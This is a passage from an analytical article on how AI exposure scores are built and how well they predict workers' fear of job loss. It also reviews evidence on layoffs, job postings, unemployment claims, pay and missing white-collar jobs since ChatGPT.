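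The rankings are much more consistent about which jobs are not exposed. Across all tasks, the scores of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have a correlation of 0.91 with β, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When they left out physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and with the human ratings of β it was slightly negative. The indices give similarly low scores to physical work such as washing dishes or laying stone, but their scores differ far more for office work, the subject of most of the argument over AI and jobs. A researcher comparing programmers with dishwashers will therefore get similar results with almost any index, but the choice of index may change the results of a comparison between programmers and accountants.

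Even with a single rubric, scores depend on who applies it. In 2023, GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same class only 66% of the time. The humans knew language models well but mostly didn't do the jobs in question. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compared scores from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, using the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%.

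Some of the rise in exposure ratings since GPT-4 may reflect real progress, since a newer model could reasonably rate AI as more capable. But progress can't explain why models of about the same age give different ratings. Lund and colleagues report that the ratings differ most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The choice of model also changes estimates of AI's effect on employment.

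*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages eight models' scores for each task, which evens out the quirks of any one model but can't remove an error that all eight share. Yin and colleagues call using AI models to score exposure "circular" in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article on their study, because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that nobody can yet check the scores against evidence to see which is right.

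O*NET describes American jobs, so researchers in other countries have to match its occupations to their own country's list. Lund and colleagues cite a Danish study that could include only occupations with a clean match.

### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Even if every index showed that AI could double a translator's output, the indexes would not show whether employers would need more translators or fewer. That would depend on how many more translations customers bought at the lower price. If they bought 50% more, employers would need a quarter fewer translators, and if they bought two and a half times as many as before, employers would need a quarter more, but the β score would be the same in both cases.

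OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) assesses 921 American occupations by what AI can do, whether people will remain essential to the work, and whether lower costs will raise demand. It sorts jobs into those facing automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. Demand is hard to predict, though, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that exposure needn't lead to job loss.

AI can also make workers more valuable at the tasks it doesn't take over. In 2023, the International Monetary Fund published an index that adjusts for this complementarity. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report its finding that high-skill occupations are exposed but also stand to gain a lot from working alongside AI. Such an adjustment requires judging which tasks people will keep doing, and that judgement goes out of date as quickly as the exposure ratings do.

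Workers' wishes might slow AI adoption in some jobs. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers between January and May 2025 how much they wanted AI to take over tasks they did themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5. The workers first had to consider how much they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46% of the 844 tasks. Workers who wanted a task automated usually said it would free up time for more valuable work.

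AI specialists rated the same tasks for what agents could do. Shao and colleagues put a task in a "Red Light" zone if the specialists thought an agent could do it but workers didn't want one to. Lund and colleagues argue that exposure scores will overpredict displacement for such tasks if workers keep control over how they do their jobs. A self-employed illustrator has some of that control because she can refuse to use AI, though her clients may still use it. A call-centre worker has little say over her own use of AI or her employer's.

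An exposure score also doesn't show how well a worker would cope with losing her job. Lund and colleagues describe an adaptability index that Sam Manning and co-authors built in 2026 to measure this. It accounts for workers' financial buffers, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, whether they could move to another area, and their age. The index measures the likely harm from displacement, so exposure scores are still needed to gauge the chance of displacement.

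Manning and co-authors found that workers in highly exposed occupations tend to be more adaptable. They are often skilled and have savings and good professional networks, so they are relatively well placed to find other work. This fits Anthropic's finding that, just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than workers with no observed exposure. In some occupations and regions, however, exposure is high and workers have few such resources.

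The pattern may also depend on the exposure measure. About 3 million jobs in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's data are in occupations that they rate as easy to train AI for but that have a low β. Workers in these occupations earn $75,798 a year on average, compared with $93,783 across all jobs, and more often live outside large cities. They are probably less able than most to cope with losing a job, and a retraining programme that chose occupations by β would miss them.

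## Do workers in the most exposed occupations worry most?

Workers in more exposed occupations expect more displacement on average, but not much more. Hartley and colleagues split American workers at the median β score. The more exposed half put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 21% on average, and the less exposed half put it at 16%. The 16% is harder to explain than the gap, because the less exposed half includes most manual and personal service jobs, where a language model can do little.

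White-collar workers were also more worried in a survey described in *What is Work For?* (2026), where 40% were concerned that AI would replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

### Fear by occupation

Few surveys are large enough to compare individual occupations. Hartley and colleagues give averages for about 20, chosen because workers in them often use AI for writing, programming or speaking. The averages cover only people who use AI at work, and all but two are based on fewer than 40 respondents. The table lists some of these averages beside observed exposure and the Boston Fed's figures for worry, which are available only by industry.

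| Kind of work | Observed exposure (Anthropic) | Expected displacement among AI users, with number of respondents (Hartley and colleagues) | Share worried about losing their job to AI (Boston Fed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Computer programmers: 75% | Software and web developers: 26.4% (228) | No separate figure |
| Customer service and sales | Customer service representatives: second highest | Cashiers: 33.7% (23) | Consumer services: 23% |
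| Office work | Data entry keyers: 67% | Secretaries and administrative assistants: 27.7% (26) | Firm services: 15% |
| Teaching | Below programmers | College teachers of social sciences: 26.7% (21); of health subjects: 4.1% (17) | Educational services: 2% |
| Manual work | Motorcycle mechanics: 0% | Electricians: 4.5% (10) | Trade, manufacturing and transportation: 3% |
| Personal service | Cooks and bartenders: 0% | Home health and personal care aides: 27.4% (33) | Leisure services: 21% |

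Manual workers have low exposure and little fear, as expected if worry rises with exposure. Programmers fit that pattern less well than they seem to. Programming has the highest observed exposure of any occupation, but developers' average expectation of AI job loss is 26.4%, barely above the 25% for all AI users. Other computing workers have lower expectations, such as 12.3% among database and network administrators. Lawyers, many of whom use AI for writing, average 10.9%. They may be counting on the parts of their job that AI can't take over, such as representing clients in court.

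Cashiers and care aides rank surprisingly high, but the cashiers' average comes from at most 23 people. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, compared with 3 points for the developers. Cashiers who use generative AI at work are also not typical of the occupation, and some may have been thinking of self-service tills. The two groups of college teachers are too small for us to tell why one average is more than six times the other. The Boston Fed's 2% for education is easier to understand, because AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom, to use Anthropic's example.

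### Interviews with 81,000 Claude users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) is a much larger study, based on 80,508 users of Anthropic's Claude who answered open-ended questions in December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude then inferred each person's occupation from the answers where it could, and judged whether the person thought AI was already replacing their role or would do so soon.

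For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the share of people who saw AI as a threat to their own jobs rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter, and software engineers mentioned it more than elementary school teachers. At that rate, the share among computer programmers, whose exposure is 75%, would be only about 10 points higher than in an occupation with no exposure. The ratio can still be large because few people in any occupation mentioned the threat. Only a fifth of respondents voiced any concern about economic displacement, and some of them were worried about other people's jobs.

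These respondents were volunteers with personal accounts, which leaves out people who use Claude only through an employer and people who avoid it. Anthropic also didn't ask the respondents directly whether they expected to lose their jobs, so a programmer who was worried but talked about something else counts as unworried.

Random errors in how Claude classified responses would make the link between fear and exposure look weaker than it is, but the way it inferred occupations could make the link look stronger. Claude relied partly on answers to a question about what people had last used a chatbot for, so somebody who had just used one to write code was presumably more likely to be labelled a programmer. Observed exposure is also calculated from what people use Claude for. Some of the apparent link between fear and occupation may therefore be a link between fear and AI use.

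Gallup's workforce panel avoids most of these problems because it is nationally representative and asks about job loss directly. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis matched the panel's four waves between 2023 and early 2026 to the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear that technology would eliminate their job within five years, and the gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. But workers with similar exposure often reported different levels of fear.

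### Industries that don't fit

More exposed workers have not always worried more. Pew Research Center's *Workers' views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (2023) reported that workers in more exposed industries saw less risk. In information and technology, 32% thought AI would help them personally more than it would hurt them over the next 20 years, and 11% thought the opposite. Among all workers, the shares were 19% and 17%. In hospitality, services and arts, 14% expected more help than harm, and 40% weren't sure.

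This conflicts with the later surveys less than it seems to, partly because Pew asked workers to weigh benefits against harms. A programmer who expected 20 years of higher pay but also a one-in-five chance of dismissal could reasonably answer "help". Many hospitality workers were undecided rather than pessimistic. Pew also collected the answers no later than early 2023, when most people had little experience of generative AI. Technology workers may have been optimistic then and grown more worried since. Gallup's widening gap is consistent with this, but its question differs too much from Pew's to confirm it.

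Worry matches exposure even less closely in the Boston Fed's December 2025 survey. Workers in consumer services and leisure services were the most worried, ahead of those in firm services. Leisure services employ many cooks and bartenders, occupations in which Anthropic found almost no use of Claude.

Some of this may be due to chance. If 60 of the Boston Fed's roughly 1,300 respondents worked in leisure services, the 21% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The true share could then be level with firm services, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the 3% in trade, manufacturing and transportation. Industries also include a mix of occupations; a hotel chain, for example, employs booking agents and accountants as well as cooks. A waiter near an office district might also expect to lose his job because AI empties the offices, a risk that exposure scores don't measure.

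Pay is another possible reason, since low-paid workers may worry more about the same risk. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, which analyzes a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, offers some support. Workers earning under $50,000 a year were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely than others to call AI a threat to their own career. White-collar, blue-collar and service workers did not differ on that question by a statistically detectable amount.

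### Does using AI make workers more afraid?

Hartley and colleagues argue that workers learn from using AI how replaceable they are. Among workers who use it on the job, expected displacement is 3.2 points higher for every additional ten hours of weekly use. The relationship holds among people of the same age, education, gender and race in the same broad occupational group, so programmers' longer hours with AI don't explain it.

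Fear also varies with what people use AI for. Hartley and colleagues divided AI users into those with above-median and below-median fear. Programming was more common in the more fearful half (16.9%, against 12.8% in the less fearful half), while writing was less common (33.9%, against 48.5%). So about 57% of those who program with AI were in the more fearful half, compared with 41% of those who write with it. Hartley and colleagues suggest that someone who drafts emails with AI sees it as help, while someone who watches it write working code sees it doing a central part of their job.

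That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every task. People who used AI for equipment maintenance and speaking were even more likely to be in the fearful half than those who programmed with it, although language models are not known for being good at equipment maintenance. Writing is also the core of some jobs, such as copywriting.

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. People who answer at random will often enter a probability far above the median and tick unusual tasks, which would make rare uses of AI look more common among fearful workers. If they also entered their weekly hours at random, long hours would be associated with high fear. The survey's attention checks should have removed many of these respondents, but probably not all.

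The effect of additional hours is also too small to explain most of the gap in fear between users and non-users. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which at 3.2 points per ten hours corresponds to 1.6 points of additional fear, but users' average is 7 points higher than non-users'. The rest may come from the first few hours of use, or from the kinds of people who use AI and the jobs they do.

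Workers might also start using AI because they fear losing their jobs. An accountant who reads that AI will replace accountants may start using it every evening to keep up. Or an employer who plans to cut staff may push everyone to use AI, which would increase both use and fear without either causing the other.

*The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) follows the same workers over time and estimates that frequent AI use is associated with perceived displacement risk 3 to 12.9 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Comparing each worker's answers over time removes the influence of lasting traits such as pessimism, but it can't show whether the fear or the AI use came first, or rule out that an employer caused both changes.

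Makridis also found that the additional fear among frequent users was up to 9 points smaller where workers felt strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. This is hard to explain if workers learn only what the software can do, since that doesn't depend on how their employer treats them. They may also learn from their managers whether the company intends to replace them with it. Contented workers may also give more positive answers about both their managers and their prospects.

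Other surveys link AI use with less concern. In EIG's survey, workers who didn't use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own career. Respondents could choose only one of threat, opportunity, no great effect or unsure, and the threat could be to job satisfaction as well as employment. A user who sees a 25% risk of losing her job and a 75% chance of doing it better might well choose "opportunity". EIG also counted personal use of AI, not just use at work. People who already dislike AI are also more likely to avoid it.

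Even Pew's early survey may show a link between using AI and fearing for one's own job. *Workers That Use AI are More Concerned it Will Take Over Jobs* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Phoenix Center reanalysed the survey answers and found heavy AI users about 10 points more likely than light users to worry about their own jobs. Because the survey was early, heavy use probably didn't mean daily work with chatbots.

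### Automation and optimism

Anthropic launched its next survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, based on a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. It counted a session as automated if the user handed over a task with little further input.

Respondents judged their own exposure well. Those in occupations with high observed or theoretical exposure said AI could do more of their work. If workers elsewhere are equally well informed, ignorance of what AI can do is not the main reason fear of job loss is only weakly related to exposure. People may know that AI can do half their tasks and still expect to keep their jobs, which is consistent with the economic theory of exposed tasks.

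People with more automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work. Yet they were also more likely to expect AI to improve their job security, pay and chances of finding a new job over the next year, as well as the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. The effects were largest for pay and finding a new job.

This need not contradict Hartley and colleagues, because hours of use differ from the share of sessions that are automated. The share of optimists can also rise without the share of pessimists falling, if fewer people are in the middle. Enthusiasts may also be more willing to hand whole tasks to Claude. Anthropic found a similar result after controlling for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm.

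The sample differs greatly from the general workforce. Around 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% were women, and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude. Ten percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. Of those, 38% named AI when asked why, or about 4% of all respondents.

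### What happens when researchers assign AI at random

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from existing differences between people who use it and people who don't. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT for three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions on a difficult text. The others did the tasks unaided.

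People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to think that AI, software or a robot would replace them within five years. They became more positive about AI in general and were less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that using AI makes people more afraid of it, at least for a session of about half an hour with the models of 2023. However, Haslberger and colleagues recorded only whether people found replacement likely, so someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 20% would probably have counted as unchanged.

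*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* used tasks closer to people's real jobs. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks typical of their occupations, and offered ChatGPT to a random half of them for the second. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Users became more concerned about AI's effects on their occupation, and also more excited. Neither increase remained two weeks later.

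The disappearance is a problem for the learning account, because people who had discovered that ChatGPT could do their work presumably hadn't forgotten it. They were also still using it more, with 34% having used it for their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. But that 16-point difference is too small to be a good test of whether continued use raises fear. Even if use caused the whole 7-point gap that Hartley and colleagues found, it would raise the group's average fear by only about 1 point.

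The link between using AI and fearing for one's own job is fairly well established, but it is not well established that use causes the fear. Neither experiment resembles working for months beside an agent that can finish a day's work alone, which could well change workers' minds even though half an hour with an early chatbot did not.

### Workers who gain little from AI

The Boston Fed asked workers who had some contact with AI how much they agreed that they had felt more productive since its introduction. It then estimated how likely workers at each level of agreement were to worry about losing their job to AI, controlling for income, industry, education, age and other characteristics.

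| More productive since AI's introduction? | Share of these workers | Worried about losing their job | Facing new, unmanageable expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

On a graph, this makes a hump. The Boston Fed's explanation is that people who strongly disagree have jobs in which AI is hard to use and have given it few or no tasks, while those who strongly agree have made themselves more valuable to their employers. In its account, workers in the middle have given AI some of their tasks without much benefit, and their employers may now expect more from them. For example, a manager might double an administrator's caseload because she now has AI, although checking its output takes as long as doing the work herself. She would have good reason to worry even if AI couldn't replace her.

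The evidence for the left side of the hump is stronger than the evidence for the right. Six per cent of the whole panel would be fewer than 80 people, so the low figure for the most productive group depends on whether about five or ten of them were worried. Some people who strongly disagreed may have reported little worry because they marked the lowest answer to every question, though.

Anthropic's interviews showed nearly the opposite pattern, a U shape. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to see it as a threat to their job. They included artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their own work but feared it would still make work harder to find. Among everyone else, the perceived threat rose steadily with the speedup they described.

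At the low end, the Boston Fed study includes many workers whose jobs AI has hardly affected, whereas everyone in Anthropic's study had chosen to use Claude, including those it slowed down.

The studies differ on whether the workers who gain the most from AI are the most worried or the least. Working faster isn't quite the same as being more productive. A translator who finishes in a third of the time may feel threatened if her clients have no more work to send, but secure if they do. The Boston Fed's study had very few people at the top of its scale, and Anthropic's included only volunteers, so neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

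### How much exposure explains

Exposure helps predict the average fear of large groups, but it predicts any one worker's fear poorly. In the figures from Hartley and colleagues, about half of workers put their risk below 5% and the average is 20%, so the other half must average at least 35%. Each half's average is therefore at least 15 points from the overall average, so the variance is at least 15², or 225. The 5-point gap between more and less exposed workers contributes at most 2.5², or 6.25. By this rough calculation, a simple split by exposure explains less than 3% of the variation in expected displacement (6.25/225). A finer exposure scale might bring that to 4% or 5%.

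Hours of AI use predict workers' worry no better. The slope of 3.2 points per ten hours has a t-statistic of 9.33, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if about 6,000 AI users answered, hours of use explain roughly 1.4% of the remaining variation (9.33² ÷ (9.33² + 6,000)).

The figures in EIG's article look far larger. It attributes 45% of people's concern about their own careers to beliefs, 37–38% to AI use, and 16–17% to personal characteristics. Those shares add up to about 100% because they divide only the variation that EIG's model explains. The 18-point gap between AI users and non-users accounts for about 4% of all the variation in whether people call AI a threat to their career. Beliefs that have little to do with AI, such as being dissatisfied with one's career or believing that good jobs are hard to find, predict fear at least as well as AI use does.

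Some of the unexplained variation is noise, so exposure must explain a larger share of the variation in workers' actual beliefs than these percentages show. An occupation's average score also misses differences among its workers, such as between a secretary who mostly types letters and one who runs an office.

Workers' expectations are also hard to test by comparing occupations, because they differ so little between the more and less exposed halves. If workers in both halves were exactly right, the more exposed half would lose only 5 more jobs per 100 to AI over two years, or about 0.2 more per 100 each month.

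## What has happened so far to jobs in exposed occupations?

An extra 0.2 job losses per 100 workers a month would be hard to detect, because about 1.1% of employed Americans already become unemployed in a typical month, and that figure varies with the business cycle and sampling error. Researchers have looked for a general rise in layoffs in exposed occupations and haven't found a clear one. They have found weaker hiring, but it began too early for AI to explain all of it.

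### Layoffs and job advertisements

Hartley and colleagues compared 85 occupation groups. They counted job advertisements using data from Lightcast, a company that collects online postings, and took job-loss figures from the monthly household survey.

A β score means little by itself, so they used it to predict the share of workers in each occupation who use AI on the job. In their survey, that share is about 3.4 percentage points higher for every extra 0.1 of β. They used this prediction instead of the adoption they observed because an insurer that was losing business might push its remaining clerks to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that were coming anyway.

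The table shows the change associated with 10 more points of predicted adoption, which is about 0.3 on the β scale. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Using the β score | Using Anthropic's observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% (−8% to +3%) | −11% (−19% to −4%) |
| Moving from work into unemployment, per month | +0.14 points (−0.10 to +0.37) | +0.24 points (−0.23 to +0.71) |
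| Moving from work out of the labour force, per month | +0.03 points (−0.11 to +0.17) | −0.01 points (−0.31 to +0.28) |

With the β score, all three ranges include zero. Hartley and colleagues conclude that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. That is right for mass layoffs, but the upper end of the range for unemployment, 0.37 points a month, adds up to about 9 extra moves into unemployment per 100 workers over two years. If the more and less exposed halves of the workforce differ by about 0.3 in β, an effect of 0.2 points a month would match workers' own expectations, and that is also well inside the range. The estimate is therefore consistent with both no effect and the modest extra risk that workers in exposed occupations report.

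The estimates for job postings and unemployment point towards harm in every version of the analysis that Hartley and colleagues tried. In one comparison, they found 4.5% fewer postings and 0.20 points more movement into unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the least exposed, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agreement between versions adds little evidence because they all use much the same data.

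Anthropic compared unemployment rates for the most exposed quarter of workers and for workers with no observed exposure. The gap between the two groups barely changed after ChatGPT's release. A white-collar equivalent of the 2007–2009 recession would have doubled unemployment among the most exposed from 3% to 6%, an increase that should have been visible in this comparison.

### Why the exposure score changes the result

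The 11% fall in postings is the only statistically significant result in the table. Hartley and colleagues discount it because Anthropic's score draws on what people use Claude for, and firms may adopt AI fastest where they are already under pressure to cut labour costs. They conclude that there is also no effect with the alternative exposure measure, which is true of layoffs but not of postings.

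The 11% fall is for a 10-point difference in predicted adoption, which corresponds to a very large difference in observed exposure, about 38 points. According to the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), fewer than 10% of workers are in occupations that score at least 40% on observed exposure, and 40% are in occupations that score zero. A 38-point difference is therefore roughly the gap between bartenders and the most exposed tenth of the workforce. A 10-point difference in observed exposure corresponds to a fall of about 3%.

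Anthropic recorded usage after ChatGPT's release, so trouble in an occupation could have affected its observed exposure score. But this is unlikely to explain the top of the ranking. Programmers use Claude heavily because it is good at writing code, whether or not their employers are struggling. Measuring use also helps because, if AI reduces hiring, it should do so mainly where people use it, and β gives high scores to plenty of work where almost nobody does. If AI were cutting hiring in a few occupations that use it heavily, we would expect a weak result with β and a strong one with observed exposure.

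But a slump in software hiring would produce the same pattern, because software jobs rank so high on observed exposure. The timing helps separate the two explanations. The New York Fed also used Anthropic's score and Lightcast postings, but its data go back to 2018. Postings for exposed occupations began falling relative to others before 2022, and the fall did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped widening after 2023, while AI was improving and spreading.

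If job postings were already falling before a given date, comparing the averages before and after it can overstate the later fall. Suppose postings for an exposed occupation, relative to others, fall from 120 in early 2021 to 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, then drop to 90 soon afterwards and stay there. The average is about 110 before the release and 90 after it, a fall of 18%, although postings fell only 10% after the release. The data used by Hartley and colleagues start in February 2021, so their estimated 11% fall probably includes some of the earlier decline, which is a better reason to doubt the estimate than the one they give.

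The New York Fed concludes that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not the main cause, which seems right. A flat gap after 2023 is consistent with AI having some effect, because the software slump could have eased just as AI began to reduce hiring.

The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* compares firms and industries instead of occupations, and finds no drop in job postings where AI adoption is higher. A bank that replaced its postings for clerks with an equal number for engineers would show no change, so losses in particular occupations are still possible.

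### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims are more up to date than most labour-market data, and they come from people who have been out of work long enough to apply for benefits. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched claims to the exposure of each claimant's last occupation. They classed occupations with a β of at least 0.49, including customer service representatives and software developers, as highly exposed, and those below 0.12, such as truck drivers, as having low exposure.

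Unemployment claims from high, middling and low-exposure occupations moved roughly in parallel through May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, and Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) extends the series to October 2026, when highly exposed workers filed about 49,800 claims, 1.3% fewer than the month before. Both figures are based on seasonally adjusted three-month averages. The job-loss data of Hartley and colleagues end almost a year earlier.

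Some groups fared worse. Among people with bachelor's degrees, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half and stayed high. Claims also rose in information and professional services, which include much of the technology sector.

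AI is a poor explanation for the 2023 peak in claims from exposed graduates. The peak came only eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues cite figures showing that business adoption of AI rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026. Claims from exposed graduates fell by about a quarter from their peak while adoption was growing. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants had started to rise months before ChatGPT was released.

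Hyman and colleagues accept this for 2023 but find it harder to explain why claims were still high in 2026. Possible explanations include AI, high interest rates, and a technology sector that never returned to its earlier pace of hiring. They also count claims without dividing by the number of people in each kind of job, so the count can change even if each worker's risk stays the same.

Researchers tested whether their method could detect AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims from those companies' workers were about 100 a week before the layoffs and jumped in the week they happened. Roughly 58% of the affected staff filed within ten weeks. This shows that claims rise quickly after mass layoffs, but the link to AI relies on the employers' own explanations. Employers may prefer to blame AI because it sounds better to investors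 than admitting they hired too many people.

The data miss workers who find another job quickly, haven't worked long enough to qualify or don't know they can claim. They also miss the self-employed, such as a freelance illustrator who loses every client to an image generator.

### Employers that adopted AI

An occupation's exposure score is the same for firms that use AI and firms that don't, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers about actual use. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and journalists, at 7,000 Danish workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

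Total hours worked at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not change relative to other workplaces after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2%. People employed at these workplaces before chatbots arrived worked as many hours afterward as comparable people elsewhere, whether or not they had stayed with the same employer.

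Some workers in these workplaces reported that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. But 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI's output. A firm with plenty of other work for its staff can save their time without cutting jobs.

The study's comparison group is weak because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even in workplaces that did nothing to support it, so the comparison is partly between workplaces with more and less AI use. Firms might also freeze hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to improve, which Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge would push their estimates toward zero. They found that early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall.

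Denmark is a reasonable guide to the United States here, since chatbot use is similar and hiring and firing are about as easy. The bigger limitation is that the records stop at the end of 2024, so they show the effect of early chatbots but very little about the effect of today's agents.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of firms were using AI, but roughly nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years.

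These executives would find it easier to tell whether AI had led them to dismiss a department than whether it had led them to hire fewer people. They may also not know how their staff use AI, since they used it themselves for only 1.5 hours a week on average. According to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, they expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, with about two-thirds of the reduction coming from less hiring.

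An average near zero can also hide a shift between jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another survey of executives, found little evidence of a near-term fall in total employment due to AI. But it found that routine clerical roles were declining, while demand for skilled technical staff was rising relative to other roles.

### Pay

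There is little sign in Denmark that employers have kept their staff but paid them less than they would have without chatbots. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT. Since then, their pay has moved in line with everyone else's, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

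*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, reached a different result for the United States. It compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and reported a 6.7% "decline in real wage growth" after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable change in employment. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the figure seems to mean that pay was 6.7% lower than it would have been, not that annual growth slowed from 3% to 2.8%, for example.

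Both studies could be right. Humlum and Vestergaard compare AI users and non-users within an occupation, so they would miss a pay cut that affected both groups. They checked for this and found that the 11 occupations had kept a stable 20% share of all earnings and hours in Denmark. But AI could have affected pay differently in the United States.

The Apollo study's estimates warrant caution, however. The estimated pay loss is 24.3% for service workers, 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and nothing significant for top earners. A real pay cut of nearly a quarter for a whole class of workers would be hard to miss. Few service occupations involve heavy use of Claude, so the estimate must depend on a small number of them. Pay for in-person jobs such as cooking and waiting tables also rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so any low-paid office job would compare poorly with them, with or without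 AI.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimate of jobs lost since ChatGPT compares employment with its past trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US. The study found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to people whom employers never hired, and names AI as a possible cause.

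This doesn't contradict the evidence on layoffs, which leaves out people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower hiring among workers in their early twenties.

The estimate depends heavily on the trend line, though. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, used data to February 2026 and put the shortfall at 3 million, twice as much. The difference probably comes from which jobs he counted and how he drew the trend. He looked at finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Three and a quarter more years at that pace would have added about 1.8 million jobs. Employment instead fell by 1.9%, or perhaps 600,000 jobs, so most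 of the 3 million is growth that didn't happen.

That growth might not have happened even without AI. The 2010s were a long recovery from a deep recession, with low interest rates for most of the decade. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so something else must have stopped the growth, even if AI later helped keep it from returning. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March of that year.

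Levanon argues that the gap is hard to dismiss as a pandemic distortion, because employment had only just returned to its trend by late 2022. The information sector, which includes many technology companies, accounts for only about 246,000 of the 3 million gap. Professional and business services account for roughly 2 million, but that category includes security guards, cleaners and temporary workers as well as lawyers and consultants. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) itself lists companies correcting pandemic overhiring and streamlining operations as causes, alongside automation.

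The best evidence that AI has played a part is that output in these sectors kept growing while employment fell. If falling demand had caused the job losses, output would have fallen too. But companies can also produce more with fewer people by removing layers of management, buying ordinary software or moving work abroad. Comparing a sector with its own past can't separate these causes from AI.

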